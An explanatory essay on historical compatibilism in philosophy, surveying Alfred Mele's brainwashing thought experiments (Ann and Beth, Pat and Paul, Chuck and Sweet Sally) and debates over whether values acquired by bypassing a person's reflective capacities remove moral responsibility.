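# Brainwashed agents and historical compatibilism: responsibility for values acquired by bypassing

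## Responsibility, determinism and the origin of a person's values

Historical compatibilists believe that people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has causes that reach back before the agent's birth, but that some ways of acquiring values take responsibility away. Much of the argument relies on stories about brainwashing. Taylor Cyr tells a mild one in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, based on a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth is a talented student with hobbies and friends. Her professor tries to persuade her to put all her energy into her studies. When that fails, he orders neuroscientists to brainwash her, without her knowledge, so that she cares more about school and less about other things. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on each side and decides to study,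 which offends the friends who were expecting her.

Few would deny that the professor has wronged Beth. It is harder to say whether her friends may blame her. Nobody lied to her about the trip or threatened her, as happens in everyday manipulation and coercion, and she thought the decision through. Many people still judge that she is not responsible. Mele illustrates the issue with two fathers in *Manipulated Agents*, a Social Trends Institute interview about his 2019 book of the same name. George and Manny are in very similar states of mind when each takes out a huge loan for his daughter's education. George developed his parental values over many years, whereas Manny cared little about his daughter until alien scientists replaced his values overnight with ones that match George's. For Mele, being morally responsible for an action means deserving moral credit or blame for it. He thinks that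 George deserves credit for the loan and Manny does not. If he is right, two people with the same present psychology can differ in responsibility purely because of how they came to have it.

### Determinism and compatibilism

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave exactly one possible future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes two threats that determinism poses to responsibility. If only one future is possible, it seems that nobody can ever do anything other than what she does. And if conditions that guarantee an action were in place before the agent was born, she does not seem to be its ultimate source. Incompatibilists accept at least one of these arguments and conclude that determinism would rule out freedom. Compatibilists believe that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true.

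Older compatibilists, such as Hobbes, thought of freedom as doing what one wants without impediment. That account is too broad, since a person who is hallucinating may do what she wants, unimpeded, and still not act of her own free will. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt changed the tradition's direction with an example. Jones has decided, for his own reasons, to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith dead and has the means to make Jones shoot if Jones shows any sign of wavering. Jones never wavers, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems no less guilty than if Black had not been there. Philosophers still argue over whether the example works, but it encouraged many compatibilists to focus on the process that actually produced the action instead of the alternatives the agent might have taken.

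Compatibilists commonly answer the worry about determinism by distinguishing causes from constraints. According to an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, irresistible urges, coercion and brainwashing reduce or remove free will, but mere causation does not. But Beth, who has been brainwashed, has no irresistible urge and nobody is coercing her. A compatibilist who counts brainwashing as a constraint therefore needs to explain why it is one.

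### Direct responsibility and thin values

Almost everyone agrees that the past matters to responsibility in one sort of case. Cyr, in *Review of Alfred Mele’s Manipulated Agents*, describes Van, a driver so drunk that he does not realise he is impaired, who kills a pedestrian without knowing it. Van is responsible for the death if he was responsible for getting so drunk. If someone had spiked his drinks, he might have been just as drunk at the wheel but not to blame. Any responsibility he has for the death is indirect, because it comes from his responsibility for getting drunk.

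If cases like Van's counted, they would settle the debate, because nobody who believes in inherited responsibility could say that history is irrelevant. So both sides discuss only direct responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defines it as responsibility for an action that is not wholly inherited from responsibility for other things. A woman who spent years making herself generous may therefore owe part of her credit for a gift to those years and still be directly responsible for giving it. Mele uses the term "internal condition" for what George and Manny share. An agent's internal condition at a time is all the psychological truths about him at that time, except any that concern how he came to be that way.

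"Values" has a deliberately thin meaning in these discussions. Mele defines valuing something as being motivated towards it and believing it to be good. A craving that a person despises does not qualify, and neither does an ideal that she acknowledges but feels no pull towards. Mele uses this definition only to make clear what the brainwashers in his stories replace, and does not offer it as a theory of what valuing is. The brainwashers change what their victim wants and what she thinks is worth wanting, and most of the difficulty arises because they change both.

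### What acting freely might consist in

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) gives the best-known compatibilist account based only on the agent's psychology. People have first-order desires, which are desires to do things, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. Frankfurt calls the first-order desire that actually moves someone to act that person's "will". A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will. Frankfurt gives the example of three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the craving not to move him, and when it does, he can truthfully say that he took the drug against his will. The wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would take steps to renew it if it began to fade.

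Frankfurt argues that the willing addict's will is not free, since his craving would prevail whatever he thought of it. But the addict still takes the drug freely, because he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him, and so he may be morally responsible for taking it. On this account, responsibility requires only that the agent endorse the desire on which she acts.

A person can also be at odds with her second-order desires, and appealing to a third order only postpones the problem. Frankfurt answered in 1971 that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask, and he later required the agent to be wholehearted, with the desire well integrated into the rest of her psychology. In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) replaced the hierarchy with a distinction between desiring and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet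 without seeing anything good in it. For Watson, an action is unfree when the agent's own motivation prevents her from getting what she most values.

Other compatibilists base responsibility on sensitivity to reasons. The most developed version is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory. A supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* explains it with the case of Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz. She would not stop dancing for $100 but would for $1,000. If she would also stop for any larger sum, and for other incentives of similar weight, her conduct fits a sane pattern. It does not if she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish the capacity to recognise reasons from the capacity to act on them, and they require less of the second. Matilda might hear that her mother is seriously hurt, see that she ought to leave,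 and go on dancing. She still counts as responsive enough. If she did not, nobody could be blamed for knowingly doing wrong. The process behind her action must respond to some moral reasons, though it need not respond to every good reason.

### Why a manipulated person can meet these conditions

Beth seems to pass all of these tests. She wants to study, and she wants that desire to be the one that moves her. Because the neuroscientists changed her values in the thin sense, she also judges what she wants to be good, so she doesn't have the kind of conflict Watson describes. The brainwashing changed how much weight she gives to various considerations, but she can still weigh them, so she is still responsive to reasons. The story allows us to suppose that she would have stopped studying if one of her friends had been rushed to hospital.

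If the brainwashing had left Beth with a compulsion to study that horrified her, Frankfurt could say that she was no more free than the unwilling addict, without asking where the compulsion came from. David Shoemaker has tried to extend this sort of answer to the harder cases by suggesting that implanted attitudes are not open to critical reflection and revision, so the victim lacks a capacity that other people have. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, replies that a manipulator need not remove that capacity. The manipulator can make the new values central to the victim's identity, so that she reflects as well as ever but generally starts from those values when she judges the rest of her life. This seems right, and it is hard to see any defect in her reasoning that is absent from other people's, since they too mostly judge the less important things in their lives by the more important ones.

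Fischer and Ravizza similarly came to think that responsiveness to reasons at the moment of action was not enough for responsibility. Someone could in principle install a reasons-responsive process in a person overnight, so they added to their theory the requirement that the agent have made the process her own in an appropriate way.

### The structural view and the historical view

On the structural view, also called internalism or nonhistorical compatibilism, direct responsibility depends only on the agent's psychology at or near the time of action. Responsibility is then like weight or shape, which an object has at a given moment regardless of how it got it. Cyr, in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, counts Frankfurt, Watson, Manuel Vargas and David Brink among the view's supporters. Frankfurt wrote in 2002 that if someone is wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does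 not matter how he got that way". He accepted that a person given a new character by a manipulator is responsible for acting on it. His reason was that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he did not think it mattered whether those circumstances were natural or the work of a designer. A structuralist can still take an interest in biography. Watson wrote in 1987 about Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys after a life of almost continuous abuse and imprisonment. Readers who learn about that life tend to become less sure how to blame him. The structuralist has to say that such a past excuses him only if it is evidence of some impairment he still had when he killed.

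Defenders of the historical view, also called externalism or historicism, hold that direct responsibility also depends on how the agent came to have her psychology. According to Mele, an agent is sometimes directly responsible for an action partly because of how he came to be in the internal condition that led to it. If he had reached the same condition by a certain other possible route and done the same thing, he would not have been responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to sunburn, which must come from the sun, and to a genuine dollar bill, which a perfect copy can never be. The thesis is modest in that it does not imply that every difference in upbringing changes what people deserve. A single sound pair like George and Manny would establish it, so the structuralist has to resist every such pair. But a compatibilist who adopts it must also identify the kind of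 history that rules out responsibility, and it cannot be merely a history in which earlier events determined later ones. The usual candidate is a history in which the new values bypassed the person's capacities to assess and revise them.

Cyr takes an intermediate position, arguing that a person's history can never by itself remove her responsibility but can reduce it. On this view, a brainwashed Beth would be responsible for what she does, but less so than someone who had shaped the same values herself.

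### Autonomy and responsibility

Two questions about Beth are easily confused. One is whether her new devotion to study is really hers, in the sense that she governs herself in having it. The other is whether she deserves blame for letting her friends down. The first is about autonomy, which is where Mele began. His *Autonomous Agents* (1995) was about self-control and personal autonomy. As Weimer recounts, Mele distinguished there between developing an attitude autonomously, possessing it autonomously, and being autonomous with regard to its influence on what one does. A person can have one of these kinds of autonomy without another. Alice, a specialist in addiction, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience directly. She develops the craving autonomously. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and tries to get rid of the craving,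 but cannot. From then on she no longer possesses it autonomously, although its history has not changed.

Alice may well be responsible for taking heroin after that point, in the indirect way that Van is responsible for the pedestrian's death, since she knowingly caused her own craving. So lacking autonomy with respect to a desire does not settle whether someone is to blame for acting on it. A person who cannot tell right from wrong might also still govern herself, and from this the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) concludes that an autonomous agent could apparently do wrong without being to blame.

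Mele used the original version of Beth's story in his 1995 book to motivate a historical account of autonomy. His later work, including the 2019 book and the 2025 paper, is mainly about direct responsibility for actions, and there he allows that people are sometimes responsible for actions that come from implanted values. It is fairly easy to agree that values implanted in someone overnight are not yet her own, but it takes a further argument to show that she deserves no blame for acting on them the next day.

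## Thought experiments in which a manipulator replaces a person's values

Mele has devised several pairs of characters, including George and Manny, that follow the same pattern. One person acquires her values in the ordinary way, often through years of effort. The other holds quite different values until a manipulator replaces them overnight with copies of hers. The next day both act alike because of these shared values, and Mele asks the reader whether both are responsible.

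### How a matched pair works

Comparing a brainwashed woman with an unmanipulated twin makes a stronger case against the structural view than describing the brainwashed woman alone. Suppose Mele had described only a brainwashed woman who endorses her new values, and a reader judged that she was not responsible. That would count against Frankfurt's claim that wholehearted endorsement is enough for responsibility. But a defender of the structural view could reply that Frankfurt had picked the wrong condition, and could look for some other present feature that the woman lacks. The twin blocks this reply because she also lacks any feature that the brainwashed woman lacks when she acts. Any new requirement that excuses one of them therefore excuses both, so the structuralist has to give them the same verdict.

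The argument works only for readers who think the unmanipulated twin is responsible. Someone who believes nobody is ever responsible for anything will excuse both twins, so comparing them won't show that reader whether an agent's history affects responsibility. Mele acknowledged in 2013 that he assumes in his stories that some agents are responsible, but this does not beg the question against compatibilists who already believe it. As Christian Helmut Wenzel notes in a review of *Manipulated Agents*, Mele is officially agnostic about compatibilism and argues only that compatibilists can include history in their account of responsibility.

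The manipulators in these stories replace a whole system of values because a smaller intervention would be less of a challenge to the structural view of responsibility. Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, gives the example of *The Manchurian Candidate*, a Cold War thriller in which Chinese scientists brainwash American soldiers into speaking and moving as required. A structuralist can explain why the soldiers are not responsible without mentioning the past, because their own desires and values play no part in what they do. Much the same is true of someone who acts on a single implanted urge so strong that it overwhelms her. A case challenges the structural view only if the victim acts on her values in the way that responsible people normally do.

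### Ann and Beth

Cyr's story about the student and the camping trip is a gentle version of one Mele published in 1995. In the original, Ann and Beth are philosophers and colleagues. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy. She has thought critically about her priorities for years and is confident that long days in the office would destroy what is good about her life. Their dean wants her to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and they decide that it is her peculiar hierarchy of values. Brainwashers then install the same hierarchy in Beth and erase everything that competes with it, and neither woman knows about any of this.

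Beth wonders why philosophy has become so enjoyable and her social life so much less satisfying. She guesses that she had grown stale without noticing. She reflects carefully on her values, finds that they fully support a life of philosophical work, and embraces that life wholeheartedly. Ann would reach the same conclusion if she examined her own priorities. Mele called what Beth now has "ersatz self-government" because the dean and his helpers chose the direction of her life.

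This story is not ideal for testing responsibility, because it describes a way of life more than an action, and few people would think of blaming Beth for working hard. Mele's explicit topic in 1995 was autonomy, but Talbert thinks the rest of the book makes it clear that Mele also meant to question Beth's responsibility. Cyr narrows the story to one action, staying at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal. Mele himself raised the moral stakes with a variant in which the brainwashers turn Beth into a psychological duplicate of Charles Manson, the American cult leader convicted of murder. Talbert believes this Beth could deserve blame for the harm she later does.

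There was also a misunderstanding about whether Ann and Beth could act otherwise. Mele supposed that their values are "unsheddable", meaning that neither woman can drop or much weaken them in the time before she acts. In *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History*, McKenna (2012) explains that he had assumed both women could still act otherwise, and that Mele then told him they could not. McKenna thinks this spoils the test. If Ann cannot help working, her freedom in working seems to come from the earlier free choices that made her so devoted. Her responsibility would then be indirect, like that of Van, the drunk driver, and everyone agrees that history matters to indirect responsibility. McKenna therefore changes the story so that both women have unsheddable values but could still have acted otherwise, in whatever sense a compatibilist would accept. This seems a sensible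 repair, and it does little damage to Mele's position, since he is prepared to recommend the same verdict for victims who could have done otherwise.

### Pat and Paul

The two agents in Mele's 2006 thought experiment are fathers, whom De Marco (2021) describes in some detail in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*. One of them, Pat, occasionally felt guilty about being a mediocre father, so he made a long-term plan to improve. After years of work, he is a wonderful father, with parental values that he could not change quickly if he tried. Today he borrows a large sum so that his daughter can start at an expensive college.

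Paul is a mediocre father too, but it doesn't trouble him. He has reflected on his selfish values for many years and identifies with them. While he sleeps, scientists who have studied Pat implant much of Pat's hierarchy of values in Paul and erase his competing values. Paul wakes up, remembers that his daughter hopes to go to an expensive college, and feels a strong desire to help. He is surprised to care so much about this and so little about the new car he had wanted. He decides that he must have tired of his selfish ways, embraces his new outlook after careful reflection, and takes out the loan later that day.

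The case of George and Manny is much the same as that of Ann and Beth, with most of the detail removed and a single, admirable decision added. A reader might excuse a brainwashed wrongdoer out of pity for her or reluctance to blame a victim, but neither motive explains why someone would deny Paul credit for a generous act.

Neither father could have done otherwise, but Mele has in mind a kind of inability that need not invite McKenna's objection again. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other. The philosopher Daniel Dennett took this to mean that Luther's capacity for rational control was unimpaired and that he saw the situation too clearly to act differently. A compatibilist who thinks such a person acts freely can treat Pat as directly responsible for the loan.

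### Chuck and Sweet Sally

The two central cases in Mele's 2019 book involve murder, and De Marco and Cyr quote both in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. In one, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was much younger, but not wholeheartedly. He freely set out to remove his reservations about this and about bullying vulnerable people, and he succeeded. He now enjoys killing people, and today he stalks and kills a homeless man called Don.

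Sally changed herself in the opposite direction from Chuck. As a teenager she came to see herself, with some justification, as self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel. She worked hard to improve and became one of the kindest people on Earth, with a character that left no room for even a desire to do anyone serious harm. One night a team of psychologists erases her values that conflict with Chuck's and implants his, leaving her memory intact. Sally wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, whom she had always found unpleasant. The desire astonishes her, but on reflection she correctly judges that it fits her values perfectly. She sees no good reason not to kill George if she can get away with it, so she makes a plan and kills him that afternoon. Mele calls the story "One Bad Day" because, as Cyr reports, the manipulators undo all their changes when Sally falls asleep that night.

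Mele judges that Chuck is responsible for killing Don and that Sally is not responsible for killing George. The table lists the three pairs.

| | Ann and Beth (1995) | Pat and Paul (2006) | Chuck and Sweet Sally (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alike in both people** | Reflection supports their values; they endorse them; they respond to reasons | The same | The same |
| **Victim's memory** | Beth can compare her new life with her old one | Paul remembers his daughter's wish | Sally's memory is intact |
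| **Origin of the values** | Ann developed hers; brainwashers gave Beth hers | Pat worked on his for years; scientists gave Paul his | Chuck cultivated his; psychologists gave Sally hers |
| **Victim's consent** | None | None | None |
| **Victim's earlier character** | Devoted to many things besides philosophy | Selfish, and content to be so | Kind, through her own efforts |

The two agents in each pair are not exactly alike. Beth and Ann have different memories, and Beth is surprised by her own enthusiasm and has a false theory about its source. These differences do not look like a promising way for a structuralist to explain why Beth would be less responsible than Ann, because people who change their minds in ordinary ways are often surprised and often wrong about the cause, and nobody excuses them for that. Wenzel shares Mele's verdicts but still finds it a subtle problem to say exactly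 which mental states must match.

A more serious worry is that Sally may not have survived the night. If the psychologists in effect destroyed her and put someone else in her body, then she is innocent simply because she did not kill George, and the story has no bearing on the historical view. De Marco and Cyr note that several philosophers have raised this worry and that others, including Mele, have argued that a person can survive such a change. The story helps Mele's side because Sally keeps her memories and has her old values back the next day. A critic would have to say that a different person existed for one day and was then replaced by the original. Talbert thinks that identity often doesn't matter here, because when someone has injured us, we want to know whether to blame the person now in front of us, whoever that is.

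### When the manipulators make Chuck kind

Mele reverses the story in "One Good Day". The manipulators give Chuck values like Sally's, and he spends the day doing charitable things that would have been unthinkable for him before. Mele judges that Chuck deserves no credit for them, though Sally would deserve credit for doing the same.

The reversal is a problem for one attractive way of excusing Sally without appealing to her history. Wolf, Nelkin and Whittle hold, roughly, that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Susan Wolf's example is JoJo, whose upbringing by his father, a vicious dictator, left him unable to recognise that what he does is wrong. On this view JoJo is not to blame. But a person who does the right thing for the right reasons has that ability, so she can deserve praise even if she could not have done otherwise. Philosophers call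 this an asymmetry view because it makes the ability to do otherwise matter for blame but not for praise.

A defender of the asymmetry view can plausibly say that Sally, with Chuck's values, was unable to see or act on the moral reasons for sparing George. That excuses her, but it also means that Chuck, who has the same values, is not directly to blame for killing Don, although he may be indirectly to blame because he freely made himself so callous. On his good day, however, Chuck helps people because he cares about them. The defender has to give both him and Paul, who made the loan, credit for doing the right thing for the right reasons.

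Nelkin and Whittle accept this result, and anyone who agrees with them will see the reversed case as support for their view. But De Marco and Cyr expect many readers to judge that Chuck deserves no credit, just as Sally deserves no blame, and the asymmetry view cannot explain both judgments. Mele can explain both, because in each story the agent acts on values that someone else put in place of the character the agent had built.

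How much this counts against the asymmetry view depends on how confident we are that the kind version of Chuck deserves no credit. That judgment seems less secure than the one about Sally. Cyr considers a despicable man who undergoes a sudden religious conversion and then does something good. He thinks the convert may deserve some credit, though significantly less than a person who had shaped the same good character herself. If Cyr is right about the convert, it is hard to see why Chuck should get none.

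### Why Mele's victims had shaped their own characters

Mele gave Sally difficult teenage years so that she was not simply born nice. He says that his preferred argument for the historical view uses people who worked hard to shape their characters, succeeded, and then had their values radically reversed overnight without their consent. He thinks that even someone who ultimately rejects the verdict in these cases can easily feel its appeal.

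Mele also uses Sally's past to explain the verdict. According to his "radical reversal suggestion", she is not responsible because killing George was not an option for her given her old character, she was to a significant extent responsible for having that character, and the manipulation left her with the values and abilities from which she killed him. He has turned this combination of facts into a formal four-part condition that is sufficient for a person not to be responsible. The condition allows him to treat Sally differently from someone who grew up with bad values, because that person never had a good character of her own making that could be erased.

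Another of Mele's stories suggests that implanting an attitude is not enough to produce the verdict that the person is not responsible. Phil believes, on philosophical grounds, that nobody is an appropriate target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. He is also kind and gives time and money to good causes. One night surgeons implant the belief that people, himself included, are appropriate targets after all. The next morning he spends several hours building a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and for once he thinks he deserves some credit. Mele admits that it would be hard to get most readers to feel that Phil is not responsible for his good deed. This seems right, because Phil was already kind before the surgeons changed his opinion about credit, and his kindness led him to help build the house.

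Relying on people like Sally limits the argument's scope. Sally loses a character that was both very good and largely her own work. The stories leave open what to say about a victim who was only fairly decent, or who had drifted into her old values without much thought. Most real people are probably somewhere between Sally and these victims.

### What the verdicts can establish

A matched pair is well suited to refuting a claim that some condition is sufficient for responsibility, such as Frankfurt's claim about wholehearted endorsement. If Sally meets this condition but is not responsible, Frankfurt is wrong, even if the condition gives the right answer in ordinary cases. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether Sally is in fact not responsible.

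Even if the verdict about Sally is correct, we cannot infer from it which feature of the story made the difference, because she differs from Chuck in several ways at once. Her change was sudden, she did not consent to it, her own reflection played no part in it, other people designed it, and it destroyed something she had worked for. Other stories can separate some of these features. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally was until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changes her in much the same way. If Natalie is not responsible either, then hostility towards the psychologists cannot be what leads people to excuse Sally. Sripada, in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, observes that compatibilists and incompatibilists mostly share the intuition that victims of brainwashing are unfree, but disagree about its source. Incompatibilists think people are responding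 to the victim's lack of ultimate control over her actions, whereas many compatibilists think people are responding to damage to her psychological capacities.

The reader's reaction may also be about something other than responsibility for the action. McKenna points out that Ann is responsible for becoming the kind of person she is, and Beth is not. A reader who senses a difference between them may be noticing that Ann is responsible for more things, rather than that Beth is not responsible for this one. A person can also deserve blame that others have good reason to withhold, and what the dean did to Beth might be such a reason. McKenna is particularly wary of Mele's suggestion that readers imagine the sweetest person they know, such as a grandmother, in the victim's place. Most people have reasons not to blame their grandmothers even when they deserve it, and the thought of a grandmother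 becoming a killer is upsetting enough to distort their judgment.

Björnsson, in *Quality of will and radical value reversals*, suggests that a reader's reaction to such a case depends on what she takes to explain the action. In his example, manipulators implant selfish values overnight in Billy, a good father of three small children, and in the morning Billy sneaks out to play golf and leaves the children at home alone. Björnsson compares this to a house that burns down after a lightning strike. Most people would say that the lightning caused the fire, but a fire engineer might take lightning for granted and blame the lack of a lightning rod. A reader who focuses on the overnight change will take it to explain what Billy did, and his selfishness will seem only an intermediate step. If she focuses instead on how little Billy cared about his children that morning, he will seem blameworthy.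 Björnsson finds that his own judgment shifts in this way. He argues that the second perspective is the right one for judging blame, so manipulation may reduce Billy's blameworthiness but does not remove it.

This explains well why a person can have conflicting reactions to the same story, but it does not show which reaction to trust. Björnsson needs a separate argument for preferring the perspective that focuses on what Billy cared about. Mele could reply that an overnight change of values is the kind of fact that should change our view of what a person did.

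The stories also cannot show that other people share Mele's verdict. He told the Social Trends Institute that his thought experiments feature "science fiction rather than science", and that reflecting on them helps us understand what responsibility is. This works only if readers can rely on their reactions. Wenzel finds the examples convincing, but says he tends to lose sight of his intuitions once Mele adds technical definitions and further conditions. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021) raises the possibility that some of Mele's opponents lack his intuition because they have a different conception of moral responsibility. If so, more elaborate pairs of stories are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the two sides are judging different things.

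## What counts as bypassing, and when it removes responsibility

Mele's verdicts on Sally and Paul leave open which feature of their stories excuses them. Many of the philosophers who agree with him point to how the two acquired their new values. Both victims could think about their values and revise them, but the manipulators went around that ability instead of appealing to it. Paul, for example, went to sleep selfish and woke up devoted to his daughter, though nobody had given him a reason to care more about her. De Marco calls theories that build on this point "bypassing views".

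### The capacities that manipulators bypass

De Marco (2022) explains in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that an attitude comes about through bypassing when a person acquires or changes it in a way that does not engage her capacities for control over her mental life. He means the capacities to assess one's values, endorse them, and keep or modify them in light of that reflection. *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life* also mentions the ability to change the strength of a desire to fit one's judgment about what one ought to do. A man who has decided to forgive his brother uses this ability when he stops himself from going over their old quarrels.

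An intervention can bypass a capacity without damaging it. The morning after the intervention, Paul could reflect as well as he could the day before, and he did. Bypassing is a fact about a person's past and need not affect their present abilities.

Under this definition, whether an influence counts as bypassing also doesn't depend on how much it changes the person. De Marco imagines a teaching technique that transforms people as thoroughly as a brain intervention might, but works closely with their powers of reflection and so doesn't bypass them. A message flashed on a screen too briefly to notice does bypass these capacities, even if it produces only a slight desire for a biscuit.

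"Nudges" are a less clear case. They are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as putting fruit at the front of a canteen. Some philosophers argue that nudges bypass at least some of our capacities, although De Marco notes that these may not be the ones that bypassing theorists care about. The definition gives little help here, since a person can engage her capacities briefly or half-heartedly.

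### Why bypassing alone does not excuse

The simplest theory is that bypassing always excuses the agent. On De Marco's formulation, an agent does not act freely if her action comes from an attitude she acquired through bypassing, and she neither arranged nor consented to the bypassing. Writers on this topic generally assume that people are directly responsible only for what they do freely, so the principle would also remove her direct responsibility.

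The principle applies only to actions that come from the bypassed attitude. Without that restriction, it would absurdly excuse unrelated actions. For example, Paul might honk obnoxiously at the car in front on his way to borrow the money for his daughter. De Marco (2021) points out in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* that Paul can surely be responsible for the honking, because the scientists' changes have nothing to do with it.

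The principle also makes an exception for people who arrange the change themselves, like Alice, the specialist who deliberately made herself a heroin addict. This exception may be too broad. Matheson (2023), in *Self-Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, argues that someone who freely and knowingly manipulates himself is not always fully responsible for what he does afterwards, though he is more responsible than if someone else had manipulated him.

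Critics have sometimes attributed the simple principle to Mele, but he and the other bypassing theorists reject it, mainly because it would excuse far too much. McKenna imagines someone who, while deliberating, is briefly distracted by bad digestion, has a spike in her blood sugar, or hears an unexpected remark about her abusive father. Any of these might change her decision without engaging her capacity for reflection, but it is hard to believe that bad digestion would make her unfree. Advertising and product design may influence people in similar ways every day. Like Mele's pairs of stories, this argument depends on the assumption that people are responsible for much of what they do, as De Marco acknowledges.

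Mele's case of Carl is a more direct counterexample. In the version Cyr quotes, Carl is three months into a six-month resolution to eat no snacks. He has a couple of medium-strength urges to snack each day, and on about one day in ten he gives in. Then a manipulator, just for fun, flashes a subliminal message that gives Carl another medium-strength urge, and Carl eats a snack. Mele thinks that if Carl is responsible when he gives in to his ordinary urges, he is plausibly responsible this time too.

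In another version, the manipulator produces such an urge about once a day, and Carl gives in about 5% of the time. He gives in to his own urges at roughly the same rate, since he has two a day and lapses once every ten days, or once in twenty urges. The manipulator has exposed Carl to temptation without making it harder to resist than usual.

The simple principle implies that Carl does not eat the snack freely, and this seems wrong. He had his own resolution to help him resist the urge, and it is usually enough. Perhaps the manipulator deserves some blame too, or Carl deserves slightly less than on an ordinary day, but neither would make Carl blameless.

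Bypassing theorists therefore require more than bypassing. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* gives a rough general formula, on which a person is not responsible for an action if it results from attitudes that changed significantly through bypassing. The theories differ mainly over what makes a change significant.

### Mele's four clauses

Mele's four-part condition, which he calls NFMR, describes a very large change. According to Mele, a person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for what he does, if all of the following are true:

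1. For years before the manipulation, his values ruled out even a desire to do something of this kind.
2. He was morally responsible for having long had values that ruled it out.
3. Very recently, manipulators changed his values suddenly and radically, so that the action came to attract him. He neither agreed to this nor bears any responsibility for it.
4. Because of the transformation, either he is unable to do otherwise, at least in the way that Luther was, or he is able to do otherwise only thanks to values that the manipulation produced and that are radically unlike the ones it erased.

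The last clause is the hardest to follow. Like Luther, Paul sees so clearly what he should do that he cannot refuse his daughter the money. But suppose the scientists had also given him a new horror of debt that would have enabled him to refuse. He could then have done otherwise, but only by relying on another attitude that the scientists gave him, so the clause would still be true of him. If he could have refused because of an old value that the scientists had overlooked, the clause would be false and NFMR would not excuse him. De Marco concludes more generally that, on Mele's view, people can be directly responsible for acting on an attitude that they are compelled to have.

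NFMR is a negative historical condition because it requires only that a responsible agent lack a certain kind of past. Mele's wording refers to manipulation, but De Marco replaces this with "bypassing" because Mele intends the condition to apply even without a manipulator.

The clause about earlier responsibility may not be essential. De Marco reports that Mele has suggested leaving it out, and thinks the remaining clauses would still be enough to show that someone is not responsible. Dropping the clause would extend the excuse to people who had merely drifted into their old values, who do not appear in Mele's favourite stories.

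Even so, NFMR covers few people. Mele does not claim that it covers every victim of manipulation, so someone it fails to excuse may still not be responsible. De Marco uses the case of Matt to show how easily a victim can fall outside it. Like Pat, Matt worked hard to become a good father. He kept some of his selfish values and often acts on them, but he puts his daughter first whenever they conflict with her interests. A team of scientists wants him to borrow money for a new car instead of for her education. They realise they don't need to implant anything, so they just erase his parental values while he sleeps. Matt wakes up, remembers that he would like a new car, and takes out a loan to buy one.

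The table applies Mele's clauses to Paul, Carl and Matt.

| | Paul borrows for his daughter | Carl eats a snack | Matt borrows for a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Old values ruled out even wanting to do it** | Yes, if he was selfish enough | No; he wanted snacks every day | No; they only stopped him from putting the car before his daughter |
| **2. Responsible for having such values** | Yes; he had reflected on his values and identified with them for years | Does not arise | Does not arise, though he had worked for the values he lost |
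| **3. Sudden, radical, unconsented change made it attractive** | Yes | No; he got one resistible urge | No; the change was sudden and unconsented, but he already liked the idea of a car |
| **4. Unable to do otherwise, or able only through implanted values** | Yes; he has a Luther-style inability | No; his own resolution lets him resist | No; nobody implanted any values in him |
| **Result of NFMR** | Not responsible | No verdict | No verdict |
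| **Judgment about the case** | Mele: not responsible | Mele: plausibly responsible | De Marco: not responsible |

De Marco thinks that Matt is no more responsible for his loan than Paul is for his. If so, NFMR is incomplete, because it doesn't settle whether Matt is responsible, but this hardly refutes it. The case is a stronger objection to a condition that Mele proposed in 2006 as sufficient for acting freely. To meet this condition, a person must be well informed and mentally healthy and act on a rational judgment about what it would be best to do, and no compelled or coercively produced attitude may influence that judgment. Matt meets the condition because he has only lost attitudes, so it implies that he takes out the loan freely.

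De Marco solves this by considering the relative strength of a person's attitudes. The scientists left Matt's wish for a car as strong as it was, but they removed the values that would have outweighed it. De Marco extends the conditions to cover attitudes like this wish, which bypassing has made stronger relative to the attitudes that used to compete with them. The comparison has to concern the decision at hand, because attitudes that compete in one decision may favour the same option in another. If Matt had once had to choose between chatting politely to a neighbour who believes in conspiracy theories and going to the beach with his daughter, his selfishness and his parental love would both have favoured the beach. De Marco also weakens Mele's first clause, so that the old values need only have ruled out deciding to act this way in similar circumstances. Matt could always have wanted the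 car, but he would not have decided to buy it at his daughter's expense.

Someone might object that the scientists did implant something in Matt, namely indifference to his daughter. De Marco answers that indifference may just be the lack of any attitude for or against her, and that even if it is a further attitude, it seems to play no part in producing Matt's decision. The scientists could also erase the indifference before Matt wakes up, and he would be no more responsible.

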